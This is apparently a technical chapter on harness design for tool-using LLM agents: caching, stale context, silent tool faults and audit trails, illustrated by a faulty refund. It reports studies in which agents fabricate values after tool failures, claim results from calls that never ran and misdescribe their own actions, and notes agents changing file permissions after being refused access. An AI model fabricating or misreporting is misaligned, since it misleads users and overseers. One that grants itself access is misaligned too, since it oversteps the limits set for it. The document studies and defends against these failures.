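In long runs, the harness can keep recent tool results in the context window and replace older ones with placeholders. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, to compare this with having a model summarise the older part of the run. In preliminary tests on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. The placeholder method kept all the agent's reasoning and actions but only the last ten tool results. The summary method kept the last ten turns and summarised earlier ones in batches of 21.

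The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Everything kept | Placeholders | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
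| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Summaries and placeholders each roughly halved the cost in four of the five setups, and summaries had no consistent advantage. Gemini with thinking solved significantly fewer problems with either method than with everything kept. Summaries also tended to make runs longer, perhaps because they obscure failures that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. Gemini without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with placeholders.

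The number of results to keep depends on the harness. OpenHands, another software agent, leaves failed attempts in the history. Keeping ten results worked badly there, and the researchers had to raise the number to 58. In a smaller test on 50 problems, they used placeholders first and summarised only when a run got very long. This cost 7% less than placeholders alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

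Recent output is often enough for fixing code, but other tasks depend more on old details. In *CarryOn*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps. Qwen3.8-27B completed 65.5% of the tasks with its full history and 53.6% with only the last five steps. CarryOn splits old results into fragments, keeps the exact text of each with a reference to its source, and uses a small model to choose which to show at each step. With this method, Qwen completed 84.5% of the same tasks. Across three benchmarks and three models, CarryOn averaged 75.7%, 13.3 points above full history. Li and colleagues trained the small model on example tasks from the same benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

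A harness with a session log can put the record's identifier in the placeholder so that the agent can fetch the exact result again. Replacing old text still has a financial cost, because model providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. Lindenbauer and colleagues put the discount at up to a factor of ten. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) warns that removing or summarising old tool results changes that text and loses the discount.

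### Caching tool results

When an agent repeats a request, a tool-result cache lets the harness return the stored result instead of calling the tool again. This differs from a provider's prompt cache, which reduces the model's work. Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolCaching* that over 40% of the calls in a film-recommendation dataset were repeats. Their caching system cut response times by up to 34% compared with standard caching rules.

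The harness looks up a cached result by its key, which has to include everything that could change the result. That means the tool's name and arguments, the account the agent is acting for, and the tool's version. Without the account, one customer might receive another's order details. The version matters because an update can change what a field means. Earlier actions can also affect the result. Nightjar caches the model's replies under the full history of requests and results so far, so it stops reusing them as soon as the model reads something new. A simpler option for tool results is to delete everything cached about an order when the agent changes that order.

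The agent can't see changes that other people make, so cached results also need an expiry time. Zhai and colleagues suggest defaults of 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 seconds for computed results and an hour for static knowledge. Even with the 60-second default, a refund agent could still pay out the old price up to a minute after a colleague corrected it.

For commands, such as sending a message or a payment, the suggested caching time is zero. If a harness answered a refund request from its cache, the agent would report a refund that nobody had sent. A service that receives the same idempotency key twice also returns a stored outcome, but that key identifies one intended payment. A cache key made from the arguments can't distinguish a retry from a second refund of the same amount that the shop also owes.

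The rule has to apply to individual calls, because one messaging tool may both read and send messages. Zhai and colleagues had a language model classify each call and estimate its expiry time, with almost 90% accuracy. That is too low for a system that handles payments, so its developer should mark the commands in code.

A cached result should go into the session log as a reuse of the earlier record, with the time of the original lookup. The harness also has to enforce expiry itself, because showing that time to the model is not a sufficient safeguard. In *TRAP* (2026), an agent given a very old result from a different task took the wrong action in all ten trials when it couldn't see the result's age and version, and in six of ten when it could.

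### Out-of-date results in the context window

A tool result in the context window is also a cached copy, usually with no expiry time. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, measured what happens when the source changes after the agent has read it. They altered a fact in a file, let the agent read the file, and then restored the original text. The agent could reread the file at any time, but with no warning, three models answered correctly in only 20, 15 and 24 of 40 tasks.

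A notice that the file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31. In a closer analysis of one model, GLM 5.2, the notice helped mainly when the agent then reread the file, which led to a correct answer in 17 of 18 cases. Showing the agent exactly what had changed, and blocking its answer until it had looked, raised the scores to 36, 31 and 38 but used far more tokens.

Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, records which file and lines each result came from. When the file changes, Concord corrects small differences directly in the context window. For larger changes, it removes the old result and prompts the agent to read the file again. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 tasks correctly. The prototype detects only changes made through one editing tool, so it would miss a colleague's edit in another program. A harness that uses this method should change only the context window,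 not the fixed record in the session log.

Updating a value doesn't update the plans an agent has based on it. In an exploratory test in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026), the agent had the new requirement but still took the wrong action from an old plan in 15 of 30 runs.

### The gap between checking and acting

Even a fresh result can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the refund case, the agent reads a price of $48.20, a colleague corrects it to $45.00 while the model is writing the payment request, and the agent pays $48.20.

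*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 agent tasks in banking, travel and office work, and found that 56 included a read followed by an action that could go wrong if the data changed in between. In one test environment, the average gap between the read and the action was 1.70 seconds. Combining the two calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to run between them. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in web-browsing agents, where the page can change while the model is generating its next click, and recommends checking the page immediately before the action.

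A last-moment check makes the gap smaller but doesn't close it. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested this on a PostgreSQL database with 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. When they forced a change into the gap, writes were unsafe in 45.5% of cases, with or without a check first. When changes came at random times, checked writes were unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts, and unchecked writes in up to 66%. Checking first is therefore useful against accidents, but much less so against someone who can time the change.

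The database can close the gap by testing a condition and making the change in one step. For order 4417, the harness could reserve the refund like this:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refund_status = 'in progress', refund_amount = 48.20
WHERE id = 4417
  AND price_usd = 48.20
  AND refund_status = 'none';
```

If the price is now $45.00, the command changes nothing and the harness doesn't pay. If the command succeeds, the harness sends the payment with an idempotency key. The payment company is outside this database, so the shop must also prevent its staff from changing the price while a refund is in progress. In the PostgreSQL tests, 9.1% of writes were unsafe when a separate service checked permission first, because someone could withdraw the permission between the check and the write.

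The condition can also be that the record's version number hasn't changed. This prevented all unsafe writes in the main tests, but it also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe, because any edit to the record, even a corrected delivery note, changes its version. Conditions on specific facts blocked none of the safe actions, but they failed in all five extra scenarios where the danger came from a fact they didn't check, such as an expired approval. The version check caught three of those five.

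The harness should supply the version number from its own record of the read. When the researchers used the number in the model's proposal instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a miscopied number sometimes matched the new version. No decisions led to unsafe writes when the harness supplied the number.

The information in the refusal affects whether the agent tries the unsafe action again. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data, tried again in 48.2% of cases. This fell to 1.6% when agents were told which condition had failed and given the current value.

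## When a tool fails or returns wrong data

An agent will pay the wrong refund if a tool returns wrong data, even if the harness stores the result exactly, passes it on by reference and checks that it is still current.

Suppose the order database lists four items totaling $48.20 for order 4417, but a fault makes it return only the first two. The reply has the right format and its error flag is set to false. An agent that adds up the two prices will refund $22.30 instead of $48.20.

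### What a fixed record contains

The harness might store this lookup as follows:

```json
{
  "record_id": "r-0192",
  "run_id": "refund-4417",
  "call_id": "call-03",
  "tool": "order_lookup",
  "tool_version": "2.4",
  "arguments_requested": {"order_id": "4417"},
  "arguments_executed": {"order_id": "4417"},
  "received_at": "2026-12-04T10:00:07Z",
  "is_error": false,
  "result": {
    "items": [
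      {"name": "Teapot lid", "price_usd": 12.50},
      {"name": "Tea towel", "price_usd": 9.80}
    ]
  },
  "supersedes": null
}
```

The `result` field holds exactly what the tool returned, and the harness adds the context. The harness keeps both the arguments the model wrote and the arguments the tool received, because a program between them may change the arguments. Gurram (2026) logged both sets in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, which made it possible to separate the agents' own mistakes from errors introduced by the experiment. If a later lookup replaces this one, the `supersedes` field in the new record identifies the old record.

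The model can't change the record either. If it later writes that the order had five items, that sentence becomes a separate entry in the session log, and code can compare it with the tool's result. Agents' accounts of their actions need checking. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) ran three agents through 12 workplace tasks, including a refund, and found that what the agents claimed didn't always match what they did.

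Some agents report results from calls that never ran. Gurram tested 13 agents and found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The harness was partly the cause. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no call ran, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. A harness could detect this by checking for a matching record before it accepts an answer.

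But a record that can't be changed also preserves false results. Every later step that cites `r-0192` gets the same two items, and replaying the run leads to the same $22.30 refund. A signed receipt would prove only that the database returned those items.

### The Carnegie Mellon fault-injection study

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured what agents do after a fault. Their test environment at Carnegie Mellon University has eight tools, for reading files, writing files, listing files, checking whether a file exists, running shell commands, querying databases, making web requests and doing arithmetic. The files and databases are real, so an agent without permission to read a file gets the operating system's own error message.

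The researchers wrote 30 tasks with known answers. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task, and each task has an alternative route to the answer. In a faulted run, one of nine faults affected the first call of a chosen kind. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on about half of retries, while the other six faults persisted.

Four agents produced 2,100 faulted runs. A separate model compared each final answer with the known one and graded it as correct, a fabrication or an honest failure. Fabrications stated wrong or unsupported values, while honest failures reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Fabrications include results that the agent calculated correctly from incomplete data. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

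DeepSeek-V4 recovered correctly in the most runs (67.6%) and fabricated in the fewest (5.5%), while Llama-3.1-8B recovered correctly in the fewest (18.9%) and fabricated in the most (25.9%). Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4, in 62.9% of runs, but still fabricated in 19.0%.

The table gives the results by type of fault, averaged over the four agents.

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
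|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated but plausible data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Resource not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

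Truncated data led to far more fabrication than any other fault, and even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of those runs. The true rate is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, it had no effect, for instance because the result had only one row. When access was refused, the models mostly admitted failure.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more for fabrication than the model does, but neither explains much by itself. The type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variance and the model for 3.8%.

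A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the content of the reply matters, because it kept the same faulty call and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received a notice that the data was unavailable. The notice helped some models more than others. Fabrication fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the notice for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B.

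### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the agent's behavior in these runs silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on it.

When faults persisted, the study found that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs where they repeated a visibly failing call at most once, compared with 7.0% of runs where they repeated it three or more times. This difference partly reflects the mix of faults, because a truncated result doesn't visibly fail and so always counts as having no retries. The figures for truncated and malformed data alone are more direct. These faults occurred in 609 runs, and in 554 of those the agent repeated the call at most once. It fabricated in 27.8% of the 554.

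Written reasoning gives an agent some chance to notice the gap. When the researchers had the agents act without reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with truncated data. An instruction never to invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, mostly by reducing fabrication after visible errors. It didn't help with truncated data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, because an agent has to notice a gap before it can report it.

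In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models and measured whether agents noticed a tool failure separately from whether they recovered from it. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detect wrong values. Instructing two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was as expected did not improve their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

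In Kraishan's test, reasoning models noticed problems at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their non-reasoning counterparts. This seems to conflict with the Carnegie Mellon result, but Kraishan counted only problems that the agent mentioned in its visible text. If a model mentioned a problem only in its hidden reasoning and then worked around it, the problem would have counted as missed. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but did not recover more often.

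### Faults with and without an error message

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that classifies tool faults by whether they produce an error message and, separately, by whether they go away on a retry. The researchers ran each of the 400 tasks without faults and with four kinds of fault. Even when the prompt warned agents that tools might fail, the recovery rate was about 37 percentage points lower for faults without an error message than for faults with one.

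The effect of the warning varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of fault-free tasks but only 5.8% when one call returned plausible wrong data, although a retry would have fixed the error. The warning raised the 5.8% to 27.8%, and it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 6.8% to 43.3%. Across the open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 18 percentage points to success on fault-free tasks but only about 5 to the recovery rate.

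In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave a model a tool that never returned a usable value, and counted the answers that asserted a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding one. With a prompt typical of deployed systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave such answers in 14.1% of cases overall. It never did so when the tool's reply carried an error status. When the status was "ok" but the tool had redacted the value, the rate was 45.3%.

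Truncation was among the least harmful faults in this test, at 3.5%, but the most harmful in the Carnegie Mellon study. The two studies truncated different things. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the one value the question asked for, so the model had nothing to report. Kaynar and colleagues removed rows from a list, and the remaining rows were enough to compute a believable total. The two-item reply for order 4417 has the same problem.

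The studies also differ on visible errors. Gemini gave no false answers after them, but the Carnegie Mellon agents fabricated in 15.3% of the runs where they were refused a file. The Carnegie Mellon tasks were longer and gave agents several tools, so an agent that couldn't read one file had other material to build an answer from. An error flag therefore helps a lot, but it doesn't guarantee an honest answer in a long task.

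Faults that produce no error message are common in real services. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested the application programming interfaces (APIs) of 15 public research services and found at least one such fault in 11 of them. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large. When asked for more records per page than they allowed, 6 of 14 services returned fewer than requested and reported success.

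Commercial services can also return wrong data without warning. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searched one people database for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The search found 28,417 people with the job title `vp` and none with `vice_president`, because the database doesn't use the longer term. Writing the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200" returned 160,884 people, the same number as leaving the size out. None of these calls produced an error. In full agent runs on such endpoints, models noticed the problem in 12% of cases but never fixed it. In 41%, they told the user that no such data existed.

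### How errors spread

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes how a small gap grows as an agent passes data on. For example, a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which is a normal limit, and the agent presents them as "the records". The paper's audit of 15 scientific tools confirmed 91 silent failures, most commonly missing data. Of these, 52 were traced to the service's API and 25 to the wrapper that connects it to the agent.

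An error at the start of a run often persists to the end. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester, and gave the agent the result of the changed call. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each with one changed and one unchanged run, the change raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where all the calls executed without errors, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

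The change turned 286 right answers into wrong ones, and in 157 of these cases the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The agent had usually asked for the right city, so a record of only the requested arguments would not have shown the cause. An evaluator who reads only the final answers can miss almost all of this damage. A panel of three language models, which compared the answers with short descriptions of the tasks, estimated an increase of only 2.5 points.

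The refund agent can spread the error in the same way. It writes $22.30 into the payment request, the payment company's confirmation repeats that amount, and the agent puts it in an email to the customer. The log now contains three entries that agree on $22.30, but the amount in all three comes from record `r-0192`. A check that only counted matching entries would treat them as evidence that the amount is correct.

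A blind retry creates false agreement when the fault persists. If a database returns the same two items every time, the second reply matches the first but adds no evidence that the first was complete. Dip and colleagues gave seven open models questions about the number of records in a catalogue, which the models queried through a service with persistent faults. The models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of faulted runs, and in 74.4% when the harness sent every call twice and used the second reply.

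Sending every call twice also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. In Li's simulated services, automatic retries that the agent didn't know about caused similar harm, cutting the share of episodes in which every action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%.

Retries work for faults that clear quickly. On the ToolMaze tasks where only the first call returned wrong data, sending every call twice gave a success rate of 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for the checking system that Dip and colleagues built. A harness can therefore retry a lookup once or twice without much risk, but it needs a stricter rule for payments. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) treat a retry after a timeout as justified only if an idempotency key makes it safe or there is proof that the first call didn't run.

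The model shouldn't have to choose the key, because the way other keys are labeled can affect whether it picks the valid one. When RetryBench added a second key to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions if the second was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 if it was labeled "Candidate recovery key".

### Checking the answer against tool results

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checks the final answer before the user sees it. They had first asked a language model whether each answer was a fabrication, but it rejected right answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 of 118 rejections). The final version does most of the work in ordinary code:

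1. The code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none of them appears there, the answer may be a fabrication.
2. If the answer contains no value that the code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks it on the next turn.
3. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code recomputes it from the rows that the tools returned, and rejects the answer if the two don't match. It does this before rejecting anything under step 1, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
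4. A language model checks the remaining answers, but only for whether they address a different question from the one in the task.

A rejection comes with advice, and the agent may revise its answer once. This limits the harm when the monitor rejects a right answer.

With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without step 4, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The final check doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the monitor also includes a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which watches the run after the first error and advises the agent. This took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run. For one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but correct recovery also fell, by 5.7 points.

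The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never activated, because it starts only after an error appears. Its checks would also have passed many of the wrong answers. For order 4417, the code would recompute $12.50 + $9.80 = $22.30 from the record and accept the refund. It could even reject the true total of $48.20, which doesn't match the two items in the record. In the study, the recomputation step did reject some right answers after misinterpreting what the task required.

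A simple search for unsupported numbers can catch fewer wrong answers than random selection. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number that no tool had returned, or if the run had produced two errors. On tasks with a checkable answer, it withheld 186 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. In a comparison run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those tasks wrong, whereas a random 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong ones. The number check had flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported.

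A refund agent's harness can avoid this mistake by checking only the fields that matter, such as the amount and the order number. It should compare them with the session log, since compaction may have removed the original result from the context window.

### Remedies by type of fault

| Fault | First remedy | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Refused access | Report the error, or use another permitted source | Retrying won't help |
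| Timeout or network error | Retry a lookup once or twice | A payment needs the same idempotency key |
| Empty, redacted or unreadable value | Turn the reply into an explicit error | An empty result can be a valid answer |
| Ignored filter | List the permitted values in the schema | The service has to enforce the list |
| Missing rows | Compare the number of rows with the stated total | The total may be wrong too |
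| Plausible wrong value | Compare it with an independent source | Two sources may share the same fault |

Returning explicit errors is the remedy that takes the least effort, because most models already respond to them well. Sethi and colleagues also required the model to begin each answer with a status line, OK or FAILED, and told it when to use FAILED. This cut false answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. More than 99% of the answers marked FAILED were honest, so a program can act on the status line. However, the tool never worked in this benchmark, so the test can't show how often a model would mark a good result as failed.

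A service can also reject bad requests instead of failing silently. In the SilentProbe tests, Li and colleagues sent malformed values to commercial services from 27 vendors. When the schema listed the permitted values or set another limit that a program could check, the caller got an explicit error in all 111 cases. When only a written description stated the limit, the call failed silently in 44 of 61. For the job-title search, adding the permitted terms to the schema cut the models' failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

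Completeness checks compare a result with something that must be true if the service works. For a list, Dip and colleagues check that every record matches the filter, that none appears twice, and that the number of records equals the stated total. For a count, they send two extra queries. Suppose the shop wants to know how many orders arrived damaged:

```text
count(damaged) + count(not damaged) = count(all)
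```

If there are 400 orders and the service ignores the filter, each query returns all 400, so the two counts add up to 800 instead of 400. The equation holds only if every order has a recorded condition and the data doesn't change between queries.

How the harness handles a failed check matters more than whether it tells the model about the failure. With a warning, the seven open models still gave wrong answers in 70.1% of faulted runs. Adding permission to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When the harness withheld the value and accepted only counts that had passed the check, wrong answers fell to 1.7%. For three GPT-5.6 models, they fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. On tasks without faults, the open models' accuracy stayed at 84.9% with withholding but dropped to 83.5% with the warning and permission to abstain.

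The drawback is that the agent often gives no answer. The open models' correct answers in runs with faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The researchers also devised six new kinds of fault after finishing the system. On these, withholding cut wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some of the faults left the equation true.

A second source can supply the missing answer only if it can fail independently of the first. Dip and colleagues also tried automatic repair, in which the harness recounts the records by another route through the same service. With the new faults, 49 of the repaired counts were wrong even though the harness had marked them as verified.

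An agent should show more restraint when it is refused access. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery after a refusal rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. But in a shop, a file's owner may have blocked access on purpose, so the agent should ask for access instead of granting it to itself.

### An order lookup that returns half its rows

The harness can handle the faulty reply for order 4417 like this, provided that the database also returns a field with the total number of items:

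1. It stores the two-item reply as a fixed record, then compares the number of items with the stated total of four.
2. It gives the model an error explaining that two of four items are missing, and withholds the two prices so that the model can't add them up.
3. It requests the missing items, or repeats the lookup once. Repeating is safe because a lookup changes nothing. If all four items arrive, the harness stores them as a new record that supersedes the first.
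4. If the items are still missing, it asks the payment company how much the customer paid for the order.
5. If the shop is refunding the whole order, the harness can use that amount after allowing for delivery charges. If only some items arrived damaged, a person has to look up their prices.

Without a stated total, a truncated reply looks the same as a complete order of two items. A total doesn't help if the database loses two items before counting them, because it then returns two items and a total of two. It is therefore worth comparing the amount with the payment company's record for every refund, even when the count matches. An order confirmation that the customer forwards by email is a weaker second source, because the customer could have changed the figures.

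If the agent has already refunded $22.30 when someone finds the fault, the old record explains that payment. Together, the old and new records show that the shop still owes the customer $25.90.

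## Finding out afterwards what went wrong

Suppose the agent has refunded $22.30 for order 4417, and the customer complains that this is too little. An auditor, who may be a developer or someone in the shop's accounts department, opens the session log and works back from the payment to find out where the amount came from and whether the mistake lay in a tool, the harness or the model.

### The provenance graph of one refund

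A provenance graph represents a run as a network of nodes joined by labelled links. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, some nodes are pieces of content, such as an email, a tool result or an amount. Others are events, such as a tool call, which have an actor and a time. A call and its result are separate nodes even if the log stores them in one entry. These are the main links for the faulty refund:

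```text
order lookup         generated      record r-0192 (two items)
calculation          used           record r-0192
calculation          generated      amount $22.30
amount $22.30        derived from   record r-0192
payment call         used           amount $22.30
payment call         generated      confirmation for $22.30
confirmation         derived from   amount $22.30
email to customer    derived from   confirmation
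customer's email     supports       "the goods arrived damaged"
```

The auditor can follow the links from the payment back to the amount, the two-item record and finally the lookup. The confirmation and the email to the customer lead back to the same record.

The order of events doesn't show whether one affected another. The agent read the customer's email before paying, but the email may not have affected the amount. Wang and colleagues define nine relations in four families, and each family needs a different kind of check.

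| Family | Relations | How to establish a link | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, generate, update | Usually read it from the harness's log | The lookup generated `r-0192` |
| Derivation | Derive | Check whether one piece of content is a transformation of another | $22.30 is the sum of the two prices |
| Causal | Trigger, depend on | Usually change or remove the source and run the step again | With all four items, the agent requests $48.20 |
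| Support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Compare the contents | The record supports "these two items cost $22.30" |

The survey's distinction between influence and support applies here. Record `r-0192` influenced the payment because the amount came from it, but it supports only the claim that two items cost $22.30. The refund also relied on the claim that the order contained nothing else, which no record supports. A record can also support a claim without influencing the agent. An order confirmation in the shop's mailbox would support $48.20 even if the agent had never opened it.

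The most reliable links are those the harness can log, such as which arguments a call used and what it returned. A person or a program has to infer whether the model would have acted differently without a certain record, because the harness can't log that. The agent's own explanations give the least reliable links, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions.

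In the refund case, the model added the prices itself, so the auditor has to infer that the amount came from the record because $12.50 + $9.80 = $22.30. If ordinary code had done the addition, the harness could have logged where the amount came from.

The auditor can test whether the missing items caused the error by replaying the run up to the calculation, substituting a complete four-item record, and letting the model continue with the payment tool switched off. If the model then requests $48.20, the missing items were probably the cause. The model's answers can vary between runs, so the auditor should repeat the test several times with each version of the record.

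### Finding the responsible step automatically

Researchers call this kind of search failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to find the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels.

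Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the agent and step responsible for a failure from the log. The models saw the whole log at once, saw it one step at a time, or searched it by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

The highest published step accuracy on Who&When now appears to be 52.7%, from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*. Their method builds a form of provenance graph before it looks for the culprit:

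1. A language model links each step to the earlier content it used.
2. It marks steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspected error came from, and whether later steps repeated or corrected it.
4. It chooses the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run.

In one example, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked a film when comparing two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The retrieved ranking contained the film, so the method correctly traced the error to step 16.

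DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of cases, depending on the model it used. The best of seven other methods reached 43.5%. When given the whole log at once, the same models found the step in only 14.7% to 17.9% of cases, so a better model alone doesn't solve the problem. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% for a different method that filters out irrelevant steps before the search.

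Failures are harder to diagnose in long runs. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) compared their own method with ten others on Who&When and with eight of them on LongRCA, a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps. Their method did best on both, but its top score was 46.7% on Who&When and 23.6% on LongRCA. Length may not explain the whole drop, because they gave the model the correct answer to each task only on Who&When.

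Step accuracy can also be misleading. In one set of retail tasks, agents often failed by leaving something out, and the benchmark usually placed the error at the end of the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading any of the run, was right 96% of the time on these tasks.

### What ordinary traces leave out

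Failures are hard to diagnose partly because the logs are incomplete. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers can't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such logs.

One study collected 220 failures with complete inputs, tool logs and descriptions of the systems. One method found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases when given all of this information, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the descriptions. A version that could also rerun the system from a suspected step reached 33%. A log of only the refund agent's messages would also be incomplete, because it would contain the figure $22.30 but not the two-item reply behind it.

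Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that component. In the refund case, they would blame a completeness check that let the two-item reply through, while under the Who&When definition the decisive step would probably be the calculation. The shop needs to know about both steps, and about the database fault behind them.

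Many developers already trace their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that describes a run as a set of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compared the standard's format for generative AI with what an auditor needs. The spans include start and end times, the roles of components and the identifiers of tool calls. They omit how much trust the harness assigns to a source, what a summary left out, which sources a memory note came from and how often an approval has been used. An auditor could see from the spans that a payment followed a lookup, but not whether the lookup supplied the amount.

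Developers can add these fields to their existing spans, so they don't need a separate tracing system. A common format for them is still under discussion. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites an Internet Engineering Task Force draft from November 2026 that proposes a standard log format for AI agents.

### The state-transfer audit study

Shah and Kathrotia's study, from November 2026, proposes that the harness write a record whenever information moves between the context window, the session log, long-term memory and the environment in which the agent acts. Such a move can let in unchecked text, lose details in a rewrite or restore only part of an earlier state. Every record has the same basic fields:

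- the kind of transfer, the step, the session, the time and a hash of the previous record, which helps to reveal tampering;
- the component that acted, the person or organization responsible, and any approval in force, with the number of times the agent has used it;
- identifiers, content hashes and labels for everything that went in;
- the same for everything that came out, with pointers to the full text;
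- the checks that the harness ran, their results, and any user constraints that still apply;
- for actions and rollbacks, the saved versions of the environment, transcript and memory, tied to the model server's cache.

The two labels are integrity, which marks how far the harness trusts the source, and confidentiality, which marks who may see the data. The table gives the main contents for each kind of transfer, with the median time to write a record and its average size.

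| Transfer | Main contents of the record | Time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (a tool result enters the context window) | Source, labels, content hash, the call that produced it | 16.0 µs | 421 bytes |
| Context assembly (the harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories) | Hashes of what it loaded, which rules have a matching control | 12.5 µs | 499 bytes |
| Compaction | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, pointer to the full transcript | 81.6 µs | 530 bytes |
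| Memory write | Sources, labels, writer, result of any verification | 15.2 µs | 504 bytes |
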